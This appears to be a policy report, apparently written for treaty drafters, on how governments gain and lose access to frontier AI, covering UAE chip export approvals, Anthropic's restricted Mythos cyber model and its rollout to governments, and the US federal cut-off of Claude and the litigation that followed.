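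G42 is also piloting what it calls a Common Operating Picture, which would show American partners in real time how the chips are used. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, it cryptographically tracks every workload on a cluster, down to the individual token. State Department official Jacob Helberg called it a voluntary framework.

Under a treaty, a state that had promised not to train frontier models could use such a system's records to prove that it was complying. But detailed logs might also reveal to a foreign government how much AI each ministry uses and when. The two governments have not published what the American partners can see, and a treaty would have to limit such access.

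G42's break with China went further than its contract with Microsoft required. The Emirati company removed Huawei equipment, sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies and began screening business partners against a US government list of restricted parties. Chavez classifies these steps as voluntary, although Washington's preferences plainly influenced them.

G42 announced its split from its Chinese suppliers in late 2023, but the first batch of its own chips under the 2025 partnership did not arrive until May 2026. It spent almost two and a half years without its alternative supplier, still waiting for much of what it wanted in return, although it could use Microsoft's machines in the meantime. A state dismantling its AI programme under a treaty should do so in stages, each one after it receives part of what it was promised.

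### How US permission moved

Before 2025 the UAE already needed a US licence for each purchase of advanced chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended the licence requirement to the whole world and sorted countries into tiers. The rule restricted chip access for many countries, including the UAE.

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the ceremony in Abu Dhabi, that it was rescinding the rule. This helped the UAE much less than it appeared to, because the department kept enforcing licence requirements for several groups of countries, including one that the UAE was in over older concerns about missile technology. The department stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, but that requirement was still in the regulations in July 2026.

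Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported in October that the first fifth of the cluster was on schedule for 2026, although the chip export rules remained undefined. On 19 November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. It reportedly did so only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

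The approval covered about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that G42 had sought. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, while the Middle East Institute says a gigawatt would support about 500,000. By those estimates, G42's allowance would fill between a third and a half of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. The Commerce Department made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them or set a delivery date. The Middle East Institute objected that chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear, so a late delivery is worth less.

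The two governments held the first meeting of their working group on 26 March 2026, four weeks into the war with Iran. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* (2026) reports that the United States called its commitments "ironclad", including continued Emirati access to American AI chips "with demonstrable security compliance". This is the closest that any statement about these deals comes to an access guarantee from a supplier state. But it covers chips, not models, specifies no quantity, and leaves open who decides whether the UAE has complied.

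Al Otaiba confirmed in May that the first batch of chips had arrived, six months after the approval and a year after the announcement. He did not say how many there were.

### What the July 2026 upgrade removed

In July BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which includes long-standing NATO allies. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), still generally requires a licence for advanced chips but exempts the recipients it names. Press coverage described the move as making chips licence-free for the UAE, which is true only for those recipients.

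| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
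| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No | BIS intends to review its applications favourably |
| Other companies | No | May apply to join the list; BIS should decide within 30 days |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user of the hardware are on the list. Separate controls on dangerous uses and blacklisted users still apply to everyone. In guidance that May, which Mondaq summarises, BIS confirmed that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence even for a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

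For other goods, the upgrade lifts restrictions that applied to the UAE because of chemical, biological and missile concerns. It also gives government agencies and the eight American groups full use of a licence exception for items such as military equipment and satellites. G42 and Core42 did not get that exception. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* stresses that the rule widens access to exceptions but does not make all controlled goods licence-free.

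Just Security calls the result "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. That is roughly right for chips for now, because the rule sets no annual limit on their purchases. But G42's permission lasts less than nine months. To stay on the list after that, G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply for a new approval.

Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. In July the company was considering selling them shares, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. The UAE may therefore secure its access by giving up majority ownership of its leading AI company. Few countries would probably sign a treaty that required this of every recipient.

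The upgrade also weakened what the United States got from the deal. It had attached its security conditions to export licences, so chips that need no licence arrive without them. Just Security points out that this removes legal limits on Chinese customers renting the chips remotely. G42's audits and monitoring can continue, but they now depend more on its own commitments and its wish to keep US approval.

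BIS made the change without advance notice or public comment, as the law allows. It classed the rule as "not significant" and estimated that it would eliminate about 50 licence applications a year, saving $950 in paperwork. A later administration could withdraw the exemption as quickly as BIS imposed its chip licence requirements on Malaysia and Singapore in November 2026.

### The war

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months after the March attacks, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters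 report carried in The Straits Times.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the map was accurate. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran had attacked.

By September the UAE was revising its plans. Four of Reuters' six sources expected the 5-gigawatt project to become a network of data centres around the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering putting halls underground and the most sensitive systems, such as military ones, inside mountains. The new plans also included missile interceptors and electronic jamming. The first phase was expected to stay where it was, with extra protection. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details, which does not contradict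 the report.

The war also changes the economics of building data centres in the UAE. Before it, the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than the United States. A Just Security analysis assumed a six-month delay, ten per cent higher building costs and war insurance at 0.5 per cent of capital spending a year, which would be $150 million a year for a $30 billion cluster. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE earns less than one in the United States.

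Hosting the computers in the Gulf put them within range of an enemy. No export licence or supply contract would have kept Amazon's damaged sites running. A treaty guarantee would need a physical fallback, such as reserved capacity in another country that the recipient could switch to within hours.

### What is running now

Stargate UAE was apparently not yet in service in mid-November 2026. A press release of 17 November carried by IT Business Net described the first 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year". Official estimates of the opening capacity have varied. Al Otaiba gave a figure of 200 megawatts in 2025, and his embassy's website later promised 500 megawatts in 2026. Even the larger figure is a tenth of the campus's planned capacity.

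G42 has received its first batch of chips, but the size of the batch is unknown. The frontier AI now available from machines in the UAE comes from services that American companies operate, such as Microsoft's cloud and the OpenAI models that check Abu Dhabi's food-import permits. So far the UAE has gained more from Microsoft's relatively modest investment than from the campus.

### Does hosting give the UAE leverage?

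Chavez argues that the Gulf states may also have leverage over the United States. Gulf governments help finance American AI companies, which may therefore avoid offending them. The host country also has legal authority over the land and buildings, which could override American intentions in a dispute. Just Security argues that Washington has given away control over computing power, one of its most valuable geopolitical assets, and finds no new Emirati security commitments in return.

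The July upgrade is the best evidence for this view, since the UAE got nearly everything it had asked for, but hosting was probably not the main reason for the upgrade. BIS justified it by citing the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its defence ties and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Just Security also notes Sheikh Tahnoun's half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The Commerce Department approved G42's chips after that purchase, although the timing does not prove that the purchase led to the approval. Few states that might join a forbearance treaty could offer an air base, investment on that scale or funding for a business founded by a president's family.

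Hosting alone gives the UAE the blunt threat of cutting the power or seizing the machines. Either would hurt OpenAI and Oracle more as the campus grew. But seizing the machines would not necessarily give the UAE the models. Microsoft has considered a "vault within a vault" design that would isolate chips and model weights from the rest of a G42 data centre, and OpenAI could use something similar. A seizure would also cut the UAE off from repairs, updates and future chips. A server in Abu Dhabi would not have kept Anthropic's suspended models available in June 2026.

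On balance, the claim that the UAE hosts computers it does not control is truer of Stargate than of the chips that G42 owns. The 35,000 chips G42 may buy under the November 2025 approval could run well over a thousand copies of a large open-weight model such as Kimi K3, with no American company operating them. This would give the UAE a real fallback if OpenAI withdrew.

Kimi K3 is Chinese, however, and the reported licence terms ban Chinese-origin technology. If that ban covers models as well as equipment, the UAE could own enough computing power to replace a lost American service and still be barred from running some of the best free alternatives. A state negotiating for hosted chips under a treaty should insist on the right to run any lawful open-weight model on them whenever the promised service stops.

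## Models withheld from government customers

A government can have a valid contract with an AI company, or a data centre full of chips, and still lack access to the company's strongest model. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its newest model too good at hacking to sell openly, and gave it only to organisations it chose. Most governments had to ask for it. Britain was testing the model within about a week, while India's cybersecurity agency waited at least six months.

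### The case for holding a model back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, along with Project Glasswing, its programme for giving access to the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as general-purpose and able to find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use.

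The argument for restricting the model is that it helps attackers as much as defenders, and defenders need time to repair the flaws it finds. Anthropic expected rivals to catch up soon. By June it estimated the gap at 6 to 12 months and warned that some developers might release such models without safeguards. Early access would give defenders a head start, and the first results support this. By the time Anthropic published *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

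Governments without access benefited too, because their officials use the same operating systems and browsers that the partners were repairing. But Glasswing partners had little reason to examine tax systems or identity registers that governments had built for themselves.

### Which governments received it

| Government or public body | Access | Time since launch | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Testing Mythos Preview by mid-April | About 1 week | Government tests |
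| United States (National Security Agency) | Mythos Preview by the end of April | About 3 weeks or less | Glasswing |
| Japan | Mythos Preview, announced 2 June | 8 weeks | Glasswing, as agreed with the US Treasury |
| European Union (ENISA, its cybersecurity agency) | Mythos 5, confirmed 10 September | 22 weeks | Invitation to Glasswing, then further talks |
| India (CERT-In, its cybersecurity agency) | Mythos, reported in autumn 2026 | 26 weeks or more | Talks with Anthropic and US officials |

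Anthropic briefed senior American officials on Mythos before the launch, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The company was in a legal dispute with the same government, which had tried to declare it a supply-chain risk after it refused to change a Pentagon contract. Federal agencies that wanted Mythos therefore asked the White House budget office whether they could use it. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in mid-April that the office had replied that it was looking into the matter.

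The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Britain was already running its own tests by then, while EU authorities knew almost nothing about the model. Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party*, which relays a Politico survey of eight agencies in continental Europe, describes the agencies as envious of the American and British governments.

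In late April Anthropic proposed widening access to about 120 organisations, and the White House objected, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials were worried about security and also thought Anthropic had too little computing power, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Five weeks later, after consulting the US government, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. This brought the total to around 200, well above the number the White House had opposed, so the objection was evidently negotiable.

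Japan obtained access through its finance ministry. At a press conference on 2 June, the minister responsible said that the participants, who included the Japanese government and some banks, were as agreed with the US Treasury (Japan Financial Services Agency, 2026). Three weeks earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Japanese side that access would take about two weeks, and the minister now considered "his commitment" largely fulfilled. This wording is unusual for a private company's product and suggests that Japan regarded the US government, at least informally, as the party that had to provide access.

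### Brussels and Delhi

In May, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission had spent weeks asking for access to Mythos without success (*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the Commission's AI Office and European governments and businesses. Commission officials arranged to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for access in person (Bloomberg Government, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). By 1 June, Anthropic had agreed to let ENISA join Glasswing.

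Anthropic maintained throughout that it needed clearance from Washington before giving any foreign government access, Quartz (2026) reported, citing CNBC. The Commerce Department's suspension order of 12 June covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier as the successor to Mythos Preview. A week later, Cisco and the security company Dragos still had access to Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA had access to neither model, and on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

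The order had ended the day before, but ENISA waited another ten weeks. The parties spent the summer negotiating how far ENISA could use the model, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). By the time ENISA received Mythos 5, Anthropic had already produced Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, as Regnier noted in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Having a second supplier therefore gave the agency some protection against delay by the first.

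Reports conflict on whether India's government has access. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reported on 6 June that government agencies and companies had secured it. The Financial Times, as relayed by IDM, also listed India among the countries in the June expansion, though Anthropic declined to confirm the list. Yet on 3 July S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, was still "talking with American counterparts to get access", according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Perhaps only companies had received the model, or the June order came before the agencies received the access they had been promised. Either way, a country's appearance on such a list does not mean that its government has access.

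Krishnan went to Washington in late June to ask for an assurance against abrupt cut-offs. American officials offered assurances of consistent access for trusted partners, according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). Eighteen days later, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported that US export restrictions were still the main obstacle.

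In the meantime, India tested its critical systems with the models it could get. Krishnan estimated that these could do 60 to 70 per cent of the work, though the rest presumably included the flaws that are hardest to find. CERT-In eventually received Mythos for controlled tests with limited data in an isolated environment, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). By then, most of the head start had gone if Anthropic was right to forecast in June that rivals could have comparable models from December.

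### Fable 5: the same model with some requests redirected

Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, gave the public most of what Anthropic had been withholding. Anthropic said at the launch that it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check users' requests. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. Anthropic tells the user when this happens. It reported that the safeguards affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

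A tax office would hardly notice the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But a national cyber agency that paid for Fable 5 would have received Opus 4.8 for much of its work, because it mostly makes the kinds of requests that Anthropic redirects. So would a public health laboratory, because at launch the safeguards covered most questions about biology and chemistry. A government negotiating for access to a named model should therefore ask which requests another model will answer.

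Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to investigate misuse, and promised not to train on the data. A state agency that used one of these models to look for weaknesses in its own systems would still leave a record of those weaknesses with a foreign company for a month, unless the agency obtained an exemption.

Such decisions are hard for governments to predict. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level capabilities would need highly robust safeguards, which no developer yet had. A week later it launched Fable 5 with safeguards it called robust enough. The two statements can be reconciled, since Fable 5 blocked most cyber work instead of separating good uses from bad ones, but a government reading the first could not have guessed that the launch was a week away.

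### Vetted access for defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI both now let security professionals apply for models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's September 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration included two levels of such access. OpenAI will approve every verified federal, state, local or tribal body for the first, Daybreak Blue, at half price. The second, Daybreak Red, is less restricted and covers advanced vulnerability research and simulated attacks. Those bodies must request it and pay the standard price, so even American public bodies have no automatic right to it. The agreement does not cover governments elsewhere, though a week earlier OpenAI had announced a separate $1 billion commitment to cyber defenders worldwide.

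Anthropic widened access in two steps. In August it began to offer Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. Customers of its security product could have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but could not give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that direct access to a model carries the most risk. The arrangement might suit a treaty, because a supplier wary of a recipient could still help it repair its systems. But the recipient would have to let the supplier's model read its code.

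The second step came on 6 October, when Anthropic reorganised its vetted access into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out in unusual detail:

- Defense Access is for tasks such as analysing malware and checking reported flaws. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access is for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. It covers up to 75 people, and Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks. A government team must name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, and show evidence of its skills.
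- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It covers up to 25 people and has no target date, because Anthropic reviews each application "in collaboration with the US government".

An independent researcher can now apply for a version of the model that the Commission could not get in May. The delay was temporary for ordinary defensive work, and the published requirements are a clear improvement on private talks in San Francisco. But a foreign government that wants the least restricted access to test its power grid must still go through a review involving American officials. Anthropic may also "review, narrow, or withdraw" access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

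### What "frontier" leaves open

Several government deals promise frontier models, but their wording usually leaves unclear whether this means the best model the supplier has built, the best it has given to any outside customer, or the best it sells to the public. In April 2026 the difference was large. Anthropic called Mythos Preview an "unreleased frontier model", and its next-best model was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic could have supplied Opus 4.6 under a contract for "frontier models" and argued that it had met the terms.

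The General Services Administration's 2025 deal with Anthropic promised frontier models "with continuous updates", yet in April agencies still had to ask whether they could use Mythos. The promise evidently did not settle the question, though this is an imperfect test because the government's dispute with Anthropic would have complicated any purchase. OpenAI's five-year agreement in Abu Dhabi and Google's promise of priority testing for Britain's AI Security Institute also refer to frontier models, but neither has a public deadline for supplying a new one.

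OpenAI's September announcement names GPT-6 Astra among the tools that agencies will get, but it does not promise the newest release or set a maximum delay, although the agreement runs until the end of 2028. Cohere's promise of its "latest" models to British research fellows is firmer. A contract that names one version can be out of date within a few months. Anthropic, for example, went from Mythos Preview in April to Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 by September, and has since added Mythos 5.2.

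The closest thing to a promise of access to the newest models is in Anthropic's October programme, whose tiers cover its most capable models "and new models moving forward". This wording is from the company's description of the programme, not an agreement with any government, and it sets no deadline for adding a new model.

### Who should decide

Anthropic's critics accept that the model was dangerous but object to how the company chose who could have it. One critic argued in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that selective distribution creates "a bottleneck for access to this power", with consequences for Europe's technological sovereignty. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes a similar point about security firms, which now compete partly on access to models.

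The objection is fair, though Anthropic did not decide alone. The White House resisted the April expansion, and the Treasury agreed to Japan's participation. When the Commerce Department relaxed its order on 26 June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to "the approved set of providers", according to a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). A foreign government therefore had to satisfy both Anthropic and the US government, neither of which had published rules for choosing among governments.

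Anthropic made much the same complaint when it was the one affected. In its June statement it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Commission could reasonably have asked Anthropic for a process like that in May. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might be the best long-term home for large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing. It did not propose letting that body decide who receives a model, but a treaty could give it that power.

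A treaty could instead promise each recipient the strongest model that the supplier gives to any outside customer. This would have covered Mythos Preview from the first day, but it might encourage a supplier to keep a dangerous model to itself, and then nobody would repair the flaws it could find. A maximum delay would do less harm. With a limit of 90 days from first outside use, Anthropic could have run the opening months of Glasswing as it did, and Britain, the United States and Japan would have had the model within the limit. The EU and India would have had a claim to it from early July.

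## How access has been suspended or ended

India and the EU could keep using their existing models while they waited for Mythos. Losing a model already in use is harder for a government, because its staff and procedures have come to depend on it. In the best-documented case, US federal agencies lost Claude in February 2026 on the president's orders, in a dispute that involved only one agency.

### The Pentagon's demand

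US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor block a forbidden use.

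In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

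On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that the government could not do without it.

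Hegseth did not carry out the second threat, but it matters to foreign customers because a supplier's home government may be able to requisition access that foreign governments can only buy. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic withdrew Claude, the administration was ready to use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was available.

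### Thirty-five days without Claude

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, the General Services Administration ended Anthropic's OneGov deal the same day and took Claude off its purchasing schedule. The government's personnel office also blocked access that day. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed within a week, and a branch of the Energy Department ordered its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. On 2 March, three days after the order to stop, the health department told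 staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

Civilian agencies, which had no part in the dispute, lost Claude almost immediately, while the Pentagon could keep it for up to six months. The military reportedly continued to use it in the war with Iran. The Pentagon wanted six months to replace a supplier it called a security risk, so a treaty should give a state with no frontier AI of its own at least that long.

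Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power and also sell to the US military. Read literally, Hegseth's ban on contractors would have made them choose between Anthropic and the military. Anthropic's customers abroad might then have lost service over a contract dispute in Washington. Government lawyers backed away from the ban in court, and it has no legal effect, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner had switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

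Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the formal designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) restored the position of 27 February but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. Lin delayed the injunction for seven days so that the government could seek an emergency stay. The government appealed on 2 April but did not request a stay. On 3 April GSA put Claude back on its platforms and purchasing schedule.

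Agencies that bought through GSA had gone 35 days without access. Some may have waited longer, because the announcement did not reconnect departments' own systems.

### The California judgment

Lin's final judgment, on 27 August, largely favored Anthropic. She held that the government may choose any AI supplier it likes but may not punish one for its public views. The government itself had in effect supplied the evidence of punishment. The Pentagon's risk memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. The same restrictions had been in place for two years without any recorded security concern, and the Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret clearance in that time. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum, completed it on 2 March. Two days later he told Amodei in an email about the contract,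 "I think we are very close here."

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the government had denied Anthropic a chance to respond before the penalties took effect, and that Hegseth had exceeded the law he relied on. Congress wrote that law to stop adversaries from sabotaging national security systems. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from those systems, but not make every military contractor boycott that supplier. The law also requires the Pentagon to consider milder measures first, and the record contained no sign that it had. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although under the department's own rules it should have come from the intelligence under secretary.

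The judgment gives a dependent user limited protection. Lin did not order any agency to buy Claude, and the Pentagon may still end its contracts by lawful means. She held that Anthropic had not shown that the president lacks the power to tell every agency to drop a supplier, so the same order might well survive in court if a president gave a neutral reason for it.

One of Anthropic's claims also failed against five bodies, including NASA and the health department, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision. A temporary suspension can therefore be harder to challenge than a permanent one, even though the user has no access to the model during either. Treaty drafters would need to state that any right of appeal covers temporary measures.

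The agencies that had lost the service were defendants in this case. Anthropic won back their access by asserting its own constitutional rights as an American company. A foreign government would have to depend on its supplier to sue, and Anthropic did not sue before complying with the Commerce Department's order in June.

Claude Gov is the version of Claude built for national security users. Once Anthropic has delivered the model to the Pentagon or its contractor, the company cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government first claimed that it could, but later dropped the claim. OpenAI, however, keeps control of its cloud-only service for the Pentagon. *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* (Tillipman, 2026) suggests that this control could constrain the military more than Anthropic's written restrictions would have. A state worried about being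 cut off should want the Claude Gov arrangement, with the model on machines that neither the developer nor its home government can reach.

That would protect the model the state already has, but not the next one. When the government's lawyers dropped the claim about remote shutdown, they argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Judge Gregory Katsas made a related point at a hearing in the parallel case, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He said AI would be "totally different from the AI of today" in three months, so a dispute about the current model is also about its successor.

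### The opposite result in Washington

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to that designation go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined on 8 April to suspend the designation. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

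On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term it considered essential, not because the company favoured regulating AI. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, having called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing.

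The two courts applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about free speech and how Claude works. Katsas noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had looked at one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. Lin is more persuasive on the motive for the February orders, because it is hard to explain why the Pentagon kept negotiating with a company it thought might sabotage its systems. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling is the better guide to what a cut-off customer can expect. When a government cites national security in wartime, judges may well defer to it, and the exclusion stays in force while they deliberate.

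On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by mid-November. The government's appeal against Lin's injunction was also still open in October, after both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

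Civilian agencies can buy Claude, but the exclusion from Pentagon contracts that involve covered systems has lasted nine months. Congress may still intervene. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of Lin's summer hearing, mentions a clause in a defence bill that would protect suppliers, rather than their customers, by stopping the Pentagon from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

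### Cut-offs by country, ownership and sanctions

More often, the supplier or its home state has cut off foreign users. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that from 9 July it would block API traffic from countries it did not support. China had never been a supported country, but developers there had been getting round the restriction, and they now had about two weeks to find an alternative. Chinese AI companies quickly offered them free usage and help with switching. Microsoft said at the time that its own service for OpenAI's models had not changed for eligible Chinese customers, so some developers could still use the models through Microsoft.

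Anthropic went further in September 2025, barring companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported countries such as China, wherever they operate. It said that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to help develop competing models. Under the rule, which took effect immediately, a Chinese-owned company in Singapore could lose access to Claude while other companies there kept it. A treaty that promised access to everyone in a country's territory would conflict with this rule, and its drafters would have to decide which prevails.

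Microsoft is the clearest example of a company cutting off part of a foreign government over how that government used its services. In September 2025 it disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The ministry kept its other Microsoft services.

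The case European officials cite most often involved email rather than AI. President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged being in contact with the court during the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Who disconnected him remains in dispute, but he lost his account because of US sanctions, without having breached Microsoft's terms. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

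Governments had replacements available for email and office software, but a frontier model would be harder to replace. During both the Commerce Department's June order and the September hold on new models for Britain's AI Security Institute, users waited for the US government to reverse its decision.

### The cases compared

| Access lost | Who decided | Notice | Stated ground | Remedy | Time to restoration |
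|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, US civilian agencies, February 2026 | The president | None for agencies; three days for Anthropic | Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms | Injunction | 35 days through GSA |
| Claude, Pentagon contracts, March 2026 | The defence secretary | Up to six months to phase out | Supply-chain risk | Court challenge, so far lost | Not restored after nine months |
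| Anthropic's top two models, foreign nationals, June 2026 | Commerce Department | Same day | National security, without details | A customer's lawsuit | 18 days |
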